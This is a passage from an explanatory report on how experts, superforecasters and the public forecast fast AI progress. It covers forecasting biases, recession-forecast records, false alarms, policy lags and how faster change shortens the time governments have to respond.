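The experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained.

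If the pilot is representative, better measurements of AI's abilities could resolve much of the disagreement about pace but would leave most of the disagreement about consequences. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied human-level general AI. The superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme events. Because the pilot had so few participants and their answers differed by several orders of magnitude, replacing a handful of them could have changed the medians considerably.

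### The dispute over the 23% figure

The most quoted estimate for rapid progress, the panel's 23%, is the average expert's forecast of the share of panellists who would choose "rapid". The institute first reported it as a probability, a mistake that critics pointed out.

The two quantities can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance. This forecaster expects 80% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 15% to choose it even if it doesn't. The answer that minimises the expected squared error is then

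0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15% = 21.5%.

Another forecaster might give rapid progress a 30% chance and expect those shares to be 70% and 5%. That forecaster's best answer would be 24.5%. An answer near 23% could therefore come from someone who thinks rapid progress is unlikely or from someone who thinks it is three times as likely. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so the published average probably mixes probabilities with predicted votes.

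The critics also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. The survey offered nothing slower, which may have led people to treat considerable progress as the minimum. The institute's researchers replied that "best match" also covers slower outcomes, and that other questions let respondents forecast very little progress. The researchers had asked about a vote because they could score forecasts of it in 2030, even if people still disagreed then about how fast AI had advanced.

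The error probably matters less for the group than for any individual answer. The 20% estimate from February 2026 comes from a survey that did ask for probabilities, and it is close to the disputed figure. But opinions may have changed in the meantime, so the two figures could be close partly by chance.

### Calm records, old trends and lists of obstacles

Superforecasters relied on past growth more than on anything else when they forecast GDP. The survey displayed the historical data prominently, and the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that this may have led people to rely on it too much. Past growth is a sensible starting point, but a long calm period is weaker evidence against a future upheaval than it seems. If an upheaval had a 4% chance each year, the chance of one within a decade would be about one in three, yet there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 75 years.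 The evidence is even weaker when the calm period came before the technology existed.

Splitting the difference between an old trend and a faster new one, as Todd often did, can also lead to large errors. Suppose a quantity used to double every year and now doubles every six months, and nobody knows whether the new pace will last. After four years, it will be 16 times as large on the old trend and 256 times as large on the new one. A forecaster who assumes the middle pace, one and a half doublings a year, predicts 64 times and is wrong by a factor of four whichever trend continues. If both trends are equally likely, the average outcome is 136 times. Giving both figures, with a probability for each, would be more useful.

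Todd also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores could rise. When progress is steady in proportional terms, a rise from 2% to 4% is equivalent to one from 10% to 20%. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, someone who adds two points every six months will expect 10% a year and a half later, but continued doubling gives 32%. The doubling must eventually stop because a score cannot exceed 100%. Todd's forecasts became more accurate after both mistakes were fixed at the end of 2025.

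Forecasters can set a probability too low by multiplying the chances of many requirements as if they were independent. Suppose fast change needs six things, including enough chips, enough electricity and willing customers, and a forecaster gives each a 70% chance. Multiplying these gives 0.7⁶, or about 12%. But meeting one requirement can make others more likely, since a boom that pays for chips may also pay for power stations. If the first has a 70% chance and each of the others has a 90% chance once the earlier ones are met, the result is 0.7 × 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

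Nobody has shown that the economists in the study multiplied probabilities across their obstacles this way. People who find a detailed disaster story convincing often make the opposite mistake and forget to multiply the probabilities of its steps.

### The record on recessions

Economists have a long record of failing to predict abrupt economic changes. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years, or about 12%. The average private forecast made in April of the year before predicted only five of these 153 recessions. In October of the recession year, it still missed 35. Forecasts by the International Monetary Fund (IMF) were about equally poor.

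Bloomberg News' *Why are economists so bad at forecasting recessions?* (2019) cites a larger count by Andrew Brigden of Fathom Consulting. Of 469 downturns since 1988, the IMF had predicted four by the spring of the year before.

These counts make forecasters look worse than they are. A growth forecast is usually a central estimate, so someone who knows only that recessions occur in 12% of years should predict growth every time. That person would miss all 153 recessions without misjudging the risk. But central estimates should change as bad news arrives, and the average forecast made in April of the recession year still missed 69 of them.

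Forecasters also revised their numbers too slowly. If a forecast uses all available information, its last revision should not help predict the next one. An and colleagues found that when private forecasters changed their growth forecast by one point between October and April, they moved it another 0.35 points in the same direction, on average, by the following October. The researchers could not detect this pattern in recession years, when forecasters revised faster but still not by enough.

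Concern for reputation could partly explain why forecasters fail to predict recessions. Suppose a false alarm harms a forecaster's reputation four times as much as a missed recession. The forecaster does best to predict a recession only when its probability exceeds 80%, the point at which the expected harm from either choice is equal (0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1). Prakash Loungani, one of the paper's authors, told Bloomberg News that weak incentives may be partly to blame, since economists have no money staked on their forecasts and a miss rarely ends a career. Forecasters may also feel safer making the same mistake as everyone else.

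An and colleagues found that forecasters also missed booms, and that their forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low in December of the boom year. Reluctance to announce bad news cannot explain these errors, and the researchers lean towards a lack of information as the main cause. Herding is still a possible explanation, because forecasters who stay close to the consensus will miss both booms and slumps.

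Recessions may be very hard to foresee. Fortune (2026) describes research by the economist Tyler Goodspeed, who found no relationship between the length of an expansion and the timing or depth of the recession that followed. Goodspeed concludes that recessions look like a series of unpredictable shocks. If so, better incentives would not improve forecasts much.

Herding is a weaker explanation for the AI forecasts because the economists answered a one-time survey rather than publishing rival forecasts every month. However, the prizes went to the best written reasons, so respondents earned nothing extra for getting a rare event right.

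### Averages and scores

A single number summarizing a group's forecasts can obscure the fact that a minority are much more worried than the rest. If five forecasters put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 3%, 30% and 60%, their median is 3% and their mean is 19.2%.

The mean is the right figure for someone who thinks each of the five is equally likely to be correct. The median is less affected by a careless answer. If the last forecaster said 100% instead of 60%, the mean would rise to 27.2% and the median would stay at 3%. But the median would also stay at 3% if the last two forecasters had seen decisive evidence that the others lacked. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 7.7%.

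Medians did well in the 2022 tournament, where they cancelled out individual errors. They are less suitable when a group has split into two camps. A planner then needs to know why the camps disagree.

The choice of average affects the results of the economists' study too. Their mean probability for rapid progress was 14%, and the median was 10%. The median economist saw a 10% chance that growth in the late 2040s would exceed 7% if progress was rapid. In the pooled distribution, which keeps the extreme opinions, that chance was 8.4%.

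Scoring seldom exposes forecasters who put rare disasters too low. If the true chance is 5%, saying 1% instead of 5% worsens the Brier score by only 0.0016 per question on average. When the event does not happen, the forecaster who said 1% does better by 0.0024. When it does, that forecaster does worse by 0.0776. The difference between the two scores therefore has a standard deviation of 0.08 × √(0.05 × 0.95) = 0.01744 per question. The number of independent questions needed before the average difference reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, is

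(2 × 0.01744 / 0.0016)² ≈ 475.

The 2022 tournament had resolved 38 questions in total by mid-2025. With that many such questions, the forecaster who says 1% has a 43% chance of finishing ahead. A logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, only reduces the number of questions needed to about 300.

Disasters are rarely independent, which makes the problem worse. Of the 153 recessions that An and colleagues list, 40 occurred in 2009, after a single financial crisis. Those 40 provide far less evidence about a forecaster's skill than 40 unrelated recessions would.

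### Is the discount correct?

Forecasters can reply that they are usually right to discount alarming scenarios because most never happen. Recession forecasts partly support this. The average private forecasts made in April of the preceding year predicted 13 recessions, eight of which did not occur. Constable (2025), in *‘Economists get it so wrong.’ Mission Impossible*, recalls that in mid-2022 many economists came close to promising an imminent American recession, which had not arrived more than two years later.

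Yet the warnings were informative. A recession followed five of the 13 warnings, or 38%, compared with 12% of all cases, so the risk after a warning was roughly three times the usual risk. Thirteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, but someone who ignored the warnings because most were wrong would have missed useful information.

Some false alarms may have been successful warnings. A writer at Econlib compares economists to structural engineers, whose job is to stop a bridge from collapsing, not to predict when it will. If a central bank cuts interest rates after a warning and the recession never comes, the forecast counts as a mistake even if the cut prevented the recession. Nobody knows how often this happens.

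We also can't infer how much weight a scenario deserves from the fact that most don't happen. A scenario with a 14% chance and one with a 1% chance will both usually look like false alarms, but they may call for very different amounts of preparation. Neither side can appeal to its past accuracy, because short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament was unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk.

Recent events give more reason to doubt the low weight forecasters put on fast AI progress than the low weight they put on severe consequences. AI capabilities have advanced faster than most forecasters expected, while GDP and employment have changed little. Economists' forecasts may be starting to reflect this. In February 2026 the median economist on the institute's panel gave rapid progress a 20% chance, double the median in the larger economic study, although the two surveys sampled different people.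 The surveys differed much less on the consequences. If progress is rapid, the panel's median economist expects 4.0% GDP growth in the late 2040s, compared with 3.5% in the larger study, and both medians put labor force participation at 55% in 2050.

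## Why does the public discount fast, severe scenarios?

The public expects slower AI progress than experts do but is less hopeful about its effects. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median forecast was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. The public also gave a major AI-driven harm event by 2050 about half the probability that experts and superforecasters did. Yet 42% of the public thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters.

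The public has also changed its mind less. The institute asks panellists to rate AI's effect by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, where credit cards score 7 and electricity 8. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

But people who doubt rapid AI progress when asked one question may not doubt it when asked another. In the Forecasting Research Institute's larger economic study, the public considered rapid progress more likely than economists, AI experts or superforecasters did. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that between 2021 and 2023 Americans came to expect sentient AI sooner. In Sweden, about a third of respondents expected AI to lead to mass unemployment, a decline of democracy or uncontrollable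 superintelligent machines, according to *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). About half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, according to Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

The public is therefore worried about AI, but tends to expect gradual harm. It also sees less difference than experts do between the outcomes of slow and rapid AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The public's two forecasts are closer together than the experts', but so are the superforecasters'.

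### Exponential growth bias

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate how large a repeatedly doubling quantity will become. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles ten times reaches 1,024. Someone who sees it go from 1 to 2 and assumes it will keep growing by 1 each time would predict 11.

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponentially growing series and asked them to continue each series by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978) summarises the result in a formula. If a series grows by a factor of e^b at each step, people continue it as if the factor were about e^(βb), with β typically below 0.2. For a series that doubles at each step, a β of 0.2 means people expect growth of about 15% a step, so after five steps they expect the series to have doubled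 when it is actually 32 times as large.

Showing people more of the series did not help, as the 1978 title indicates. People did considerably better when the numbers fell instead of rising, but even then only about a quarter of those who saw numbers gave statistically correct answers, according to *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, describes one seminal and still widely cited early study as seriously flawed, but later researchers have found the bias with other methods.

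In one 1983 test, American interviewers asked heads of household to imagine buying $1,000 of furniture and paying for it in 12 monthly instalments. Respondents guessed the total they would pay, and then the interest rate this implied. The most common total was $1,200. Because the buyer pays off part of the debt each month, $200 of interest on that loan amounts to about 35% a year, but the most common answer was 18%. Stango and Zinman calculate in *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink* that fewer than 1% of respondents gave a rate that matched their own total, and that over 99% of the wrong answers were too low.

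Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, attribute such errors to exponential growth bias. They found that households with more of this bias borrowed more and saved less, even after allowing for many other differences. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, estimated that about a third of a representative American sample ignored compounding entirely, even though participants were paid for accurate answers. A simple graph did not reduce the bias.

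During the pandemic, researchers could study the bias when it mattered for public health. In March 2020, with Swiss schools and most shops closed, Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 students a scenario in which a country's 974 cases of a disease grow to about a million in 30 days. Some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated the number of days until the millionth case. The table shows the median answers and, in brackets, the share of students who underestimated the growth.

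| Growth rate given to students | Cases after 30 days | Days until 1 million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | 15,000 (90%) | 30 (42%) |
| Doubling every 3 days | 256,000 (67%) | 30 (21%) |

Adding 26% of the original 974 cases every day would give about 8,600 cases, so the median answer of 15,000 is much closer to straight-line growth than to the correct number. Among students asked to name a date, the median answer was correct. People who knew about the bias still showed it.

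The students also undervalued precautions. Hand-washing and distancing would have slowed growth to 9% a day and prevented about 985,000 cases within the month, but the median estimate among students given growth rates was 8,600. When the researchers asked how much time the measures would gain, the median answer was 60 days and the correct answer was 50.

### Correcting the bias

Short explanations reduced people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth during the pandemic. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) surveyed Americans in March 2020 about how many cases the country had had on each of the past five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so on average they underestimated the growth by 45.7%. In a second study, a three-sentence reminder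 that cases were doubling every three days partly corrected this error and raised support for social distancing.

In a third study, everyone learned the doubling time, but only some participants had to work out the 15-day forecast in three-day steps. Those who did gave final estimates 173% higher than people who guessed the final number directly, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021) found a similarly strong bias among German students that November, and a simple lesson again reduced it and raised approval of contact restrictions. Logarithmic charts, where each doubling has the same height, also helped the 122 participants in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*.

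But exponential growth bias is a poor explanation for the public's 2037 forecast. The median member of the public expected the length of the software tasks AI can complete to double from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to three hours by the end of the year, which was close to the experts' forecast. If it kept doubling at that pace, it would pass eight hours around the end of 2027. Someone who instead assumed linear growth, adding 1.5 hours every eight months, would still predict eight hours by the spring of 2029, eight years before the public's date. The question also asked for a date, the format in which the Swiss students did best.

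Many respondents probably expected progress to slow sharply, or answered the two questions without comparing them. Expecting a slowdown is often reasonable, since most growth eventually levels off, as epidemics do when they run out of people to infect. However, the figure METR published in May had already passed the public's forecast for the end of the year.

### Waiting to see what others do

Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that life will go on as usual even after a warning. Most office workers have heard the fire alarm many times without seeing a fire there, so when it rings, they finish an email or check whether anyone else is leaving. Researchers who study evacuations call this checking "milling".

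In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke. Ten others each sat with two actors who had been told to ignore it, and only one of those ten reported it. The actors' calm suggested that nothing was wrong, although they knew no more about the smoke than the student did.

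Checking with others often makes sense, because it filters out false alarms with little effort. It works badly when everyone is waiting for everyone else, or when there is little time to respond. In the kitchen fire, a parent who phones a neighbour before waking the children delays the response by the length of the call.

Something similar could happen with AI, although a fire is a much simpler threat. A worker who reads an alarming forecast and sees colleagues carrying on as usual may conclude that the forecast is exaggerated, and the colleagues may conclude the same from watching the worker. People may also judge a threat by how their political allies respond to it. Lammers and colleagues found that conservatives underestimated the growth of Covid-19 more than liberals did, while President Trump was playing it down. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising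 quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in September 2026. We cannot tell from the poll whether party leaders caused that gap.

### Learning from experience

People treat rare events differently depending on how they learn about them. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered students a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Some students read the odds, and 36% of them took the gamble. Others had to discover the odds by pressing buttons and watching the outcomes, and 72% of them took it.

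Small samples explain part of the difference. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss (0.9⁷ = 0.48). Those who do see it may still give it too little weight if their most recent tries went well.

Descriptions can have the opposite effect and lead people to give a rare event too much weight. A survey question about an AI disaster describes the disaster, so people may tell a pollster that they are worried. They may still behave as though such a disaster will never happen, because none has happened during their working lives.

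Using AI shows people what the technology can do without their having to live through a disaster. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,000 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*. Those who used AI at work put their chance of losing their jobs to it within two years at 25%, compared with 18% for those who didn't. Among workers in similar occupations, those who used AI ten more hours a week put the chance 3.2 percentage points higher. People who used AI for programming or mathematics tended to be more afraid than those who used it for writing.

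The researchers think workers learn from using AI that it can replace them. Another possible explanation is that people in the most replaceable jobs find more uses for it. An experiment can separate the two, and *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports one with 1,041 working-age British adults. Trying generative AI did not make participants feel more at risk, and it improved their opinion of the technology. They nonetheless became more supportive of progressive social policy. A single session in 2024 is a weak test of the effects of months of daily use, particularly with today's far more capable models.

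### Other people's jobs

Far more people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs than fear for their own. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 64% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In June 2026 a majority feared job losses from AI, according to The American Bazaar's *Over 50% Americans fear job loss over AI, new poll shows* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*, reports that adults in an October survey of more than 7,300 expected AI to help the economy grow but not to add jobs. Yet only 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Saad (2026) in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*.

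People can expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still expect to keep their own without contradiction, though many writers see this as wishful thinking. If AI eliminated a tenth of all jobs, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and nine in ten workers could still be right to expect to keep theirs. The two predictions also cover different periods, since a 60-year-old can expect upheaval within 20 years and still retire first. A better test for wishful thinking is to ask people how likely they are to lose their job and how likely a similar worker is to lose theirs.

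When researchers ask for a probability, workers do not seem complacent on average. In Hartley and colleagues' survey, the mean estimate of the chance of losing one's job to generative AI within two years was 20%. In 2024, American workers put their chance of losing their job for any reason at 13% a year, or about 24% over two years, so the estimate for AI alone is nearly as high as the earlier estimate for all causes. Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of AI on layoffs or job postings so far.

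Individual estimates varied widely around the mean, however. Among workers who did not use AI at work, 53% put the risk below 5%, while a smaller number of very worried people pulled the average up. Some workers may be discounting a real danger, and others may be greatly overestimating it.

### Do false alarms make people stop listening?

A false alarm is a good reason to trust a source somewhat less. Suppose you think either 30% or 5% of a forecaster's warnings come true, and you consider the two rates equally likely. You should then give the next warning a 17.5% chance of coming true. After five false alarms in a row, that chance falls to about 9.5%. Ignoring the sixth warning would still be a mistake if the danger is great and the precaution requires little money or effort.

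Tornado warnings provide some of the best field evidence, because American forecasters issue thousands of them and most are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. This suggests that people had stopped taking shelter, although the researchers could not observe that directly.

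A 2019 survey of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States by JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues found no such effect. A county's actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether its residents said they would take shelter. Residents didn't know the rate and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter likewise found that false alarms had little influence on whether people in South Carolina evacuated for later hurricanes in 1996. People may act differently when a siren sounds at night than they say they would in a survey, so Simmons and Sutter's evidence on deaths deserves considerable weight. But areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't measure.

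AI warnings are harder to learn from than tornado warnings. A tornado warning expires within about an hour, and afterwards people know whether a tornado came. A warning that AI may cause mass unemployment "within years" can remain unresolved for a decade, and people may remember the boldest predictions as the view of all experts. If a predicted event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 10% chance can lose credibility because someone else said it was certain.

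### Telling people that AI may arrive sooner

Telling people that AI will soon take jobs appears to change their views very little. Menon and Zhang (2025), in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and the fourth received no forecast. People given earlier dates were generally no more worried about losing jobs than those given later ones, and no more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Reading any forecast raised concern about unemployment somewhat but did not change policy preferences.

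Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. The researchers suggest people may have found it more credible, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). The survey took place in March 2024, when 2026 was less than two years away. With about 610 people in each of the four groups, a comparison between two groups would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. The experiment is therefore good evidence against large effects but could easily have missed small ones.

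The Covid-19 corrections did change support for policy. Participants could see cases rising every day, and the proposed measure would protect them within weeks. In the AI experiment, participants had to accept a disputed forecast, imagine its consequences and decide that a particular programme would help.

Many people may also have already wanted action. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found that they knew little about AI and automation, that pessimism about the effect on jobs was widespread, and that many wanted government intervention. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which Americans wanted AI development to slow down but not stop. Someone who already supports retraining because jobs may disappear by 2040 has little reason to change their answer if the date moves to 2030.

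### When ignoring a warning is sensible

Many people can reasonably pay little attention to warnings of remote risks. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will cost them $60,000 in lost earnings, and a $3,000 course would reduce that loss by a quarter. On average the course would save them $1,500 (10% of $15,000), which is less than its price, so it isn't worth taking. It would break even at a 20% chance, which is the average risk that workers reported to Hartley and colleagues, though the workers' estimates covered only two years.

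People also have little practical reason to study the subject. A bus driver who spends a month learning about AI timelines will probably not drive differently afterwards, and a single vote hardly ever decides an election. Worry also does harm if the danger never arrives, because workers who fear layoffs cut their spending before they lose any income.

This is a good reason for individuals not to prepare much, but it does not make their forecasts accurate. It also doesn't apply to anyone whose decisions affect many people. A labour ministry that studies the same forecasts can use the results for millions of workers, so the research costs very little per person. Yet ministers have less reason to pay for it if voters aren't asking for it, especially because voters tend to reward disaster relief more than prevention. Individuals can still take precautions that don't depend on a forecast about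 AI, such as saving three months' wages, which would help after a layoff whatever the cause.

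## How does faster change shorten the time to respond?

A worker who has saved three months' wages can use them the day after a layoff, but a government that wants to help that worker takes much longer to do so.

### The four lags

In *Monetary and Fiscal Framework for Economic Stability* (1948), the economist Milton Friedman divided the delay in economic policy into three lags: from the need for action to its recognition, from recognition to action, and from action to its effects. The second lag includes both making a decision and carrying it out. A government can remove the delay in deciding by agreeing on a tax change in advance, but as Friedman noted, it still has to print forms, inform taxpayers and give tax collectors time to adjust. Splitting the second lag in two divides response time into recognition, decision, implementation and effect.

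A measure that is quick to start may be slow to work. A central bank can buy bonds very quickly, but Friedman thought the effects would probably take the longest to appear. Government building projects take the longest to start, but they employ people almost immediately once they begin. Friedman called this reasoning "highly conjectural". Later evidence supports the part about central banks. Using British and American data from 1953 to 2001, *The Lag from Monetary Policy Actions to Inflation* finds that monetary policy takes over a year to have its peak effect on inflation.

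Late action can be worse than none, because a stimulus that takes effect only once a recovery is under way makes the next boom bigger. Partly for this reason, Friedman preferred automatic responses. When people lose their jobs, benefit payments rise and tax receipts fall before any official has noticed a recession, so there is no recognition lag.

Even if a minister acts in time, the problem may get worse for a year before the policy takes effect. George Shultz, a former US Treasury secretary, said that "the economist's lag is the politician's nightmare," as quoted in Lumen Learning's *Policy Implications of the Neoclassical Perspective*.

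Suppose it takes six months to recognize a problem, six months to decide on a response, 12 months to implement it, and another 12 months for it to take effect. The total response time is then 36 months. Real response times range from hours to decades.

### The response window

Suppose people get the first usable warning when some quantity reaches a level S, serious harm occurs at a level H, and the quantity doubles every D months. It has to double log₂(H/S) times to get from S to H, so

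window = D × log₂(H/S).

If the harmful level is 64 times the warning level, the quantity has to double six times to reach it, because 2⁶ = 64. The table compares the time this takes with a 36-month response. The last column gives the problem's size, as a share of the harmful level, at the latest point when a 36-month response can start and still finish in time. That share is 2^(−36/D), where D is the doubling time in months.

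| Doubling time | Window | Time to spare | Latest starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 144 months | 108 months | 35% |
| 7 months | 42 months | 6 months | 1/35 |
| 4 months | 24 months | 12 months too few | 1/512 |

With the slowest growth, a government could wait nine years after the warning to start and still finish in time, but with the fastest, it would finish too late even if it started on the day of the warning. The same formula applies to epidemics, with time measured in days, and to bank runs, with time measured in hours. Security engineers use a similar inequality to decide when to replace encryption.

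The two shorter doubling times are close to real figures for AI. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023.

Early warning adds less time when a problem grows fast. Spotting the problem at half the previous warning level adds one doubling time to the window, which is two years in the slowest case and four months in the fastest. To gain the missing 12 months in the fastest case, forecasters would have to spot the problem at an eighth of the original warning level. Shortening the response by a year would also make up the 12 months, and it saves a year at any growth rate.

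### Why early action looks premature

Suppose a benefits office would collapse if it received 512,000 fraudulent claims a month, and the number doubles every four months. If the office needs 36 months to respond, it has to start when it is receiving 1,000 a month. Four months earlier it was receiving 500, so an official who expects the number to keep rising by 500 every four months would think the office had about 340 years before it collapsed.

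A year into the preparations, the office would be receiving 8,000 claims a month, less than 2% of the harmful number. After two years it would be receiving 64,000, an eighth of the harmful number. Anyone who judges the programme by the current number of claims will think it a waste of money for most of its life. They may still think so if the programme works, because it will have prevented the flood of claims.

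But the sceptics' doubts are reasonable, because at 1,000 claims the number still has to double nine times to reach the harmful level, and growth could stop at any stage. If each further doubling has a 90% chance of happening, the chance of all nine is 0.9⁹, or 39%. When the number doubles every 24 months, the office can wait until only one and a half doublings remain, and the chance is then about 85%. With fast growth, planners have to act on weaker evidence, and more of their preparations will turn out to be unnecessary.

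### Problems that arrive together

The window formula deals with one problem at a time, but a ministry or a court faces many. Suppose an office can handle ten cases a year on average, working on one at a time. In the simplest standard model of a queue, where arrivals and handling times both vary randomly, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is

1 / (capacity − arrivals).

With five cases arriving each year, the average delay is 1/(10 − 5), or 0.2 years. With nine, it is one year, so an 80% rise in cases makes the average delay five times as long. If ten or more arrive each year, the backlog keeps growing.

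The work on each case still takes about five weeks, and the rest of the year is spent waiting. Staff can speed up the most urgent cases by dropping everything else for them. If two of the nine cases are urgent, those two take about six and a half weeks on average, but the other seven take 15 months. Adding capacity helps more. An increase from ten cases a year to 11 would cut the average time per case from a year to six months.

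An office whose staff are always busy has the least room for a surge in cases, though it may look efficient. The simple model also assumes that cases arrive independently, but a new technology can cause several problems at once, which makes the queue longer than the model predicts.

### Fewer chances to correct mistakes

Governments seldom get a new policy right the first time. A 144-month window has room for four 36-month attempts in a row, while a 42-month window has room for only one. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one of four works is 94%.

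Lessons from the first attempt also go out of date. Over 36 months, a problem that doubles every 24 months grows nearly threefold, while one that doubles every seven months grows 35-fold. Rules that worked for a few thousand automated job applications may be useless for a hundred thousand. Officials could try shorter experiments, but they would be guessing if they changed a policy again before seeing the effect of the first change.

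### When the speed itself does the damage

A system can fail because conditions change too quickly, even if the same change would be harmless when made slowly. Mathematicians call this rate-induced tipping. Ritchie, Alkhayuon and colleagues (2023), in *Rate-induced tipping in natural and human systems*, explain it with a ball resting in a well beside a hill. The ball stays in the well if the landscape slides sideways slowly, but if the landscape moves suddenly, the ball ends up on the far side of the hill and rolls away. The well is still there, but it has moved too fast for the ball to keep up. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) describes this more formally. The system has a stable state at every moment, and whether it tips depends on how fast that state moves.

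*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) describes a simple case in which change is steady. The system lags behind by a distance equal to the speed of the change divided by the speed of recovery, and it fails if that distance is more than it can tolerate.

Insurance may be an example, and WTW's *The potential for rate induced climate tipping points in insurance markets* (2023) applies the idea to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an insurer goes bankrupt if its premiums are more than $30 per policy below the cost of claims. Each year it raises premiums by half of the previous year's gap. If the cost of claims rises by $10 a year for ten years, the gap goes from $10 to $15 to $17.50 and never reaches $20. If it rises by $20 a year for five years, the gap goes from $20 to $30 to $35, and the insurer fails in the third year. The total rise is $100 per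 policy in both cases, and the insurer survives it when it is spread over ten years.

Slowing such a change can prevent the failure even if the change eventually goes just as far. But Ritchie and colleagues show that undoing a change too quickly can also tip a system. By analogy, if hospitals had reorganised their work around an AI system, banning the system overnight might do more harm than phasing it out.

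Ritchie and colleagues demonstrate rate-induced tipping in models of predators and prey, an ocean current and an electricity grid. Researchers can write equations for these systems and calculate how quickly conditions can change before the system tips. Nobody has comparable equations for a court or a school system, so for most institutions rate-induced tipping is a plausible danger of unknown size.

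### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the past century's discoveries and inventions all arriving in the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. Astronauts reach the moon in 1929. If politics speeds up as well, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

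The 20-minute decision is a little misleading because it assumes that everything speeds up equally. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that history would then take the same course in less time. They worry instead that technology will speed up while people do not, which they compare to living through a century of ordinary technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In that world, Kennedy and Khrushchev would still have negotiated at human speed, and their crisis might still have lasted 13 days. But the missiles that caused it could have been ready within two years of Hiroshima instead of 17, so governments would have had far less time to learn how to live with nuclear weapons.

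The thought experiment doesn't show that such a decade is likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for that separately, on the grounds that the amount of thinking AI can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. They expect less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development.

### When each doubling is faster than the last

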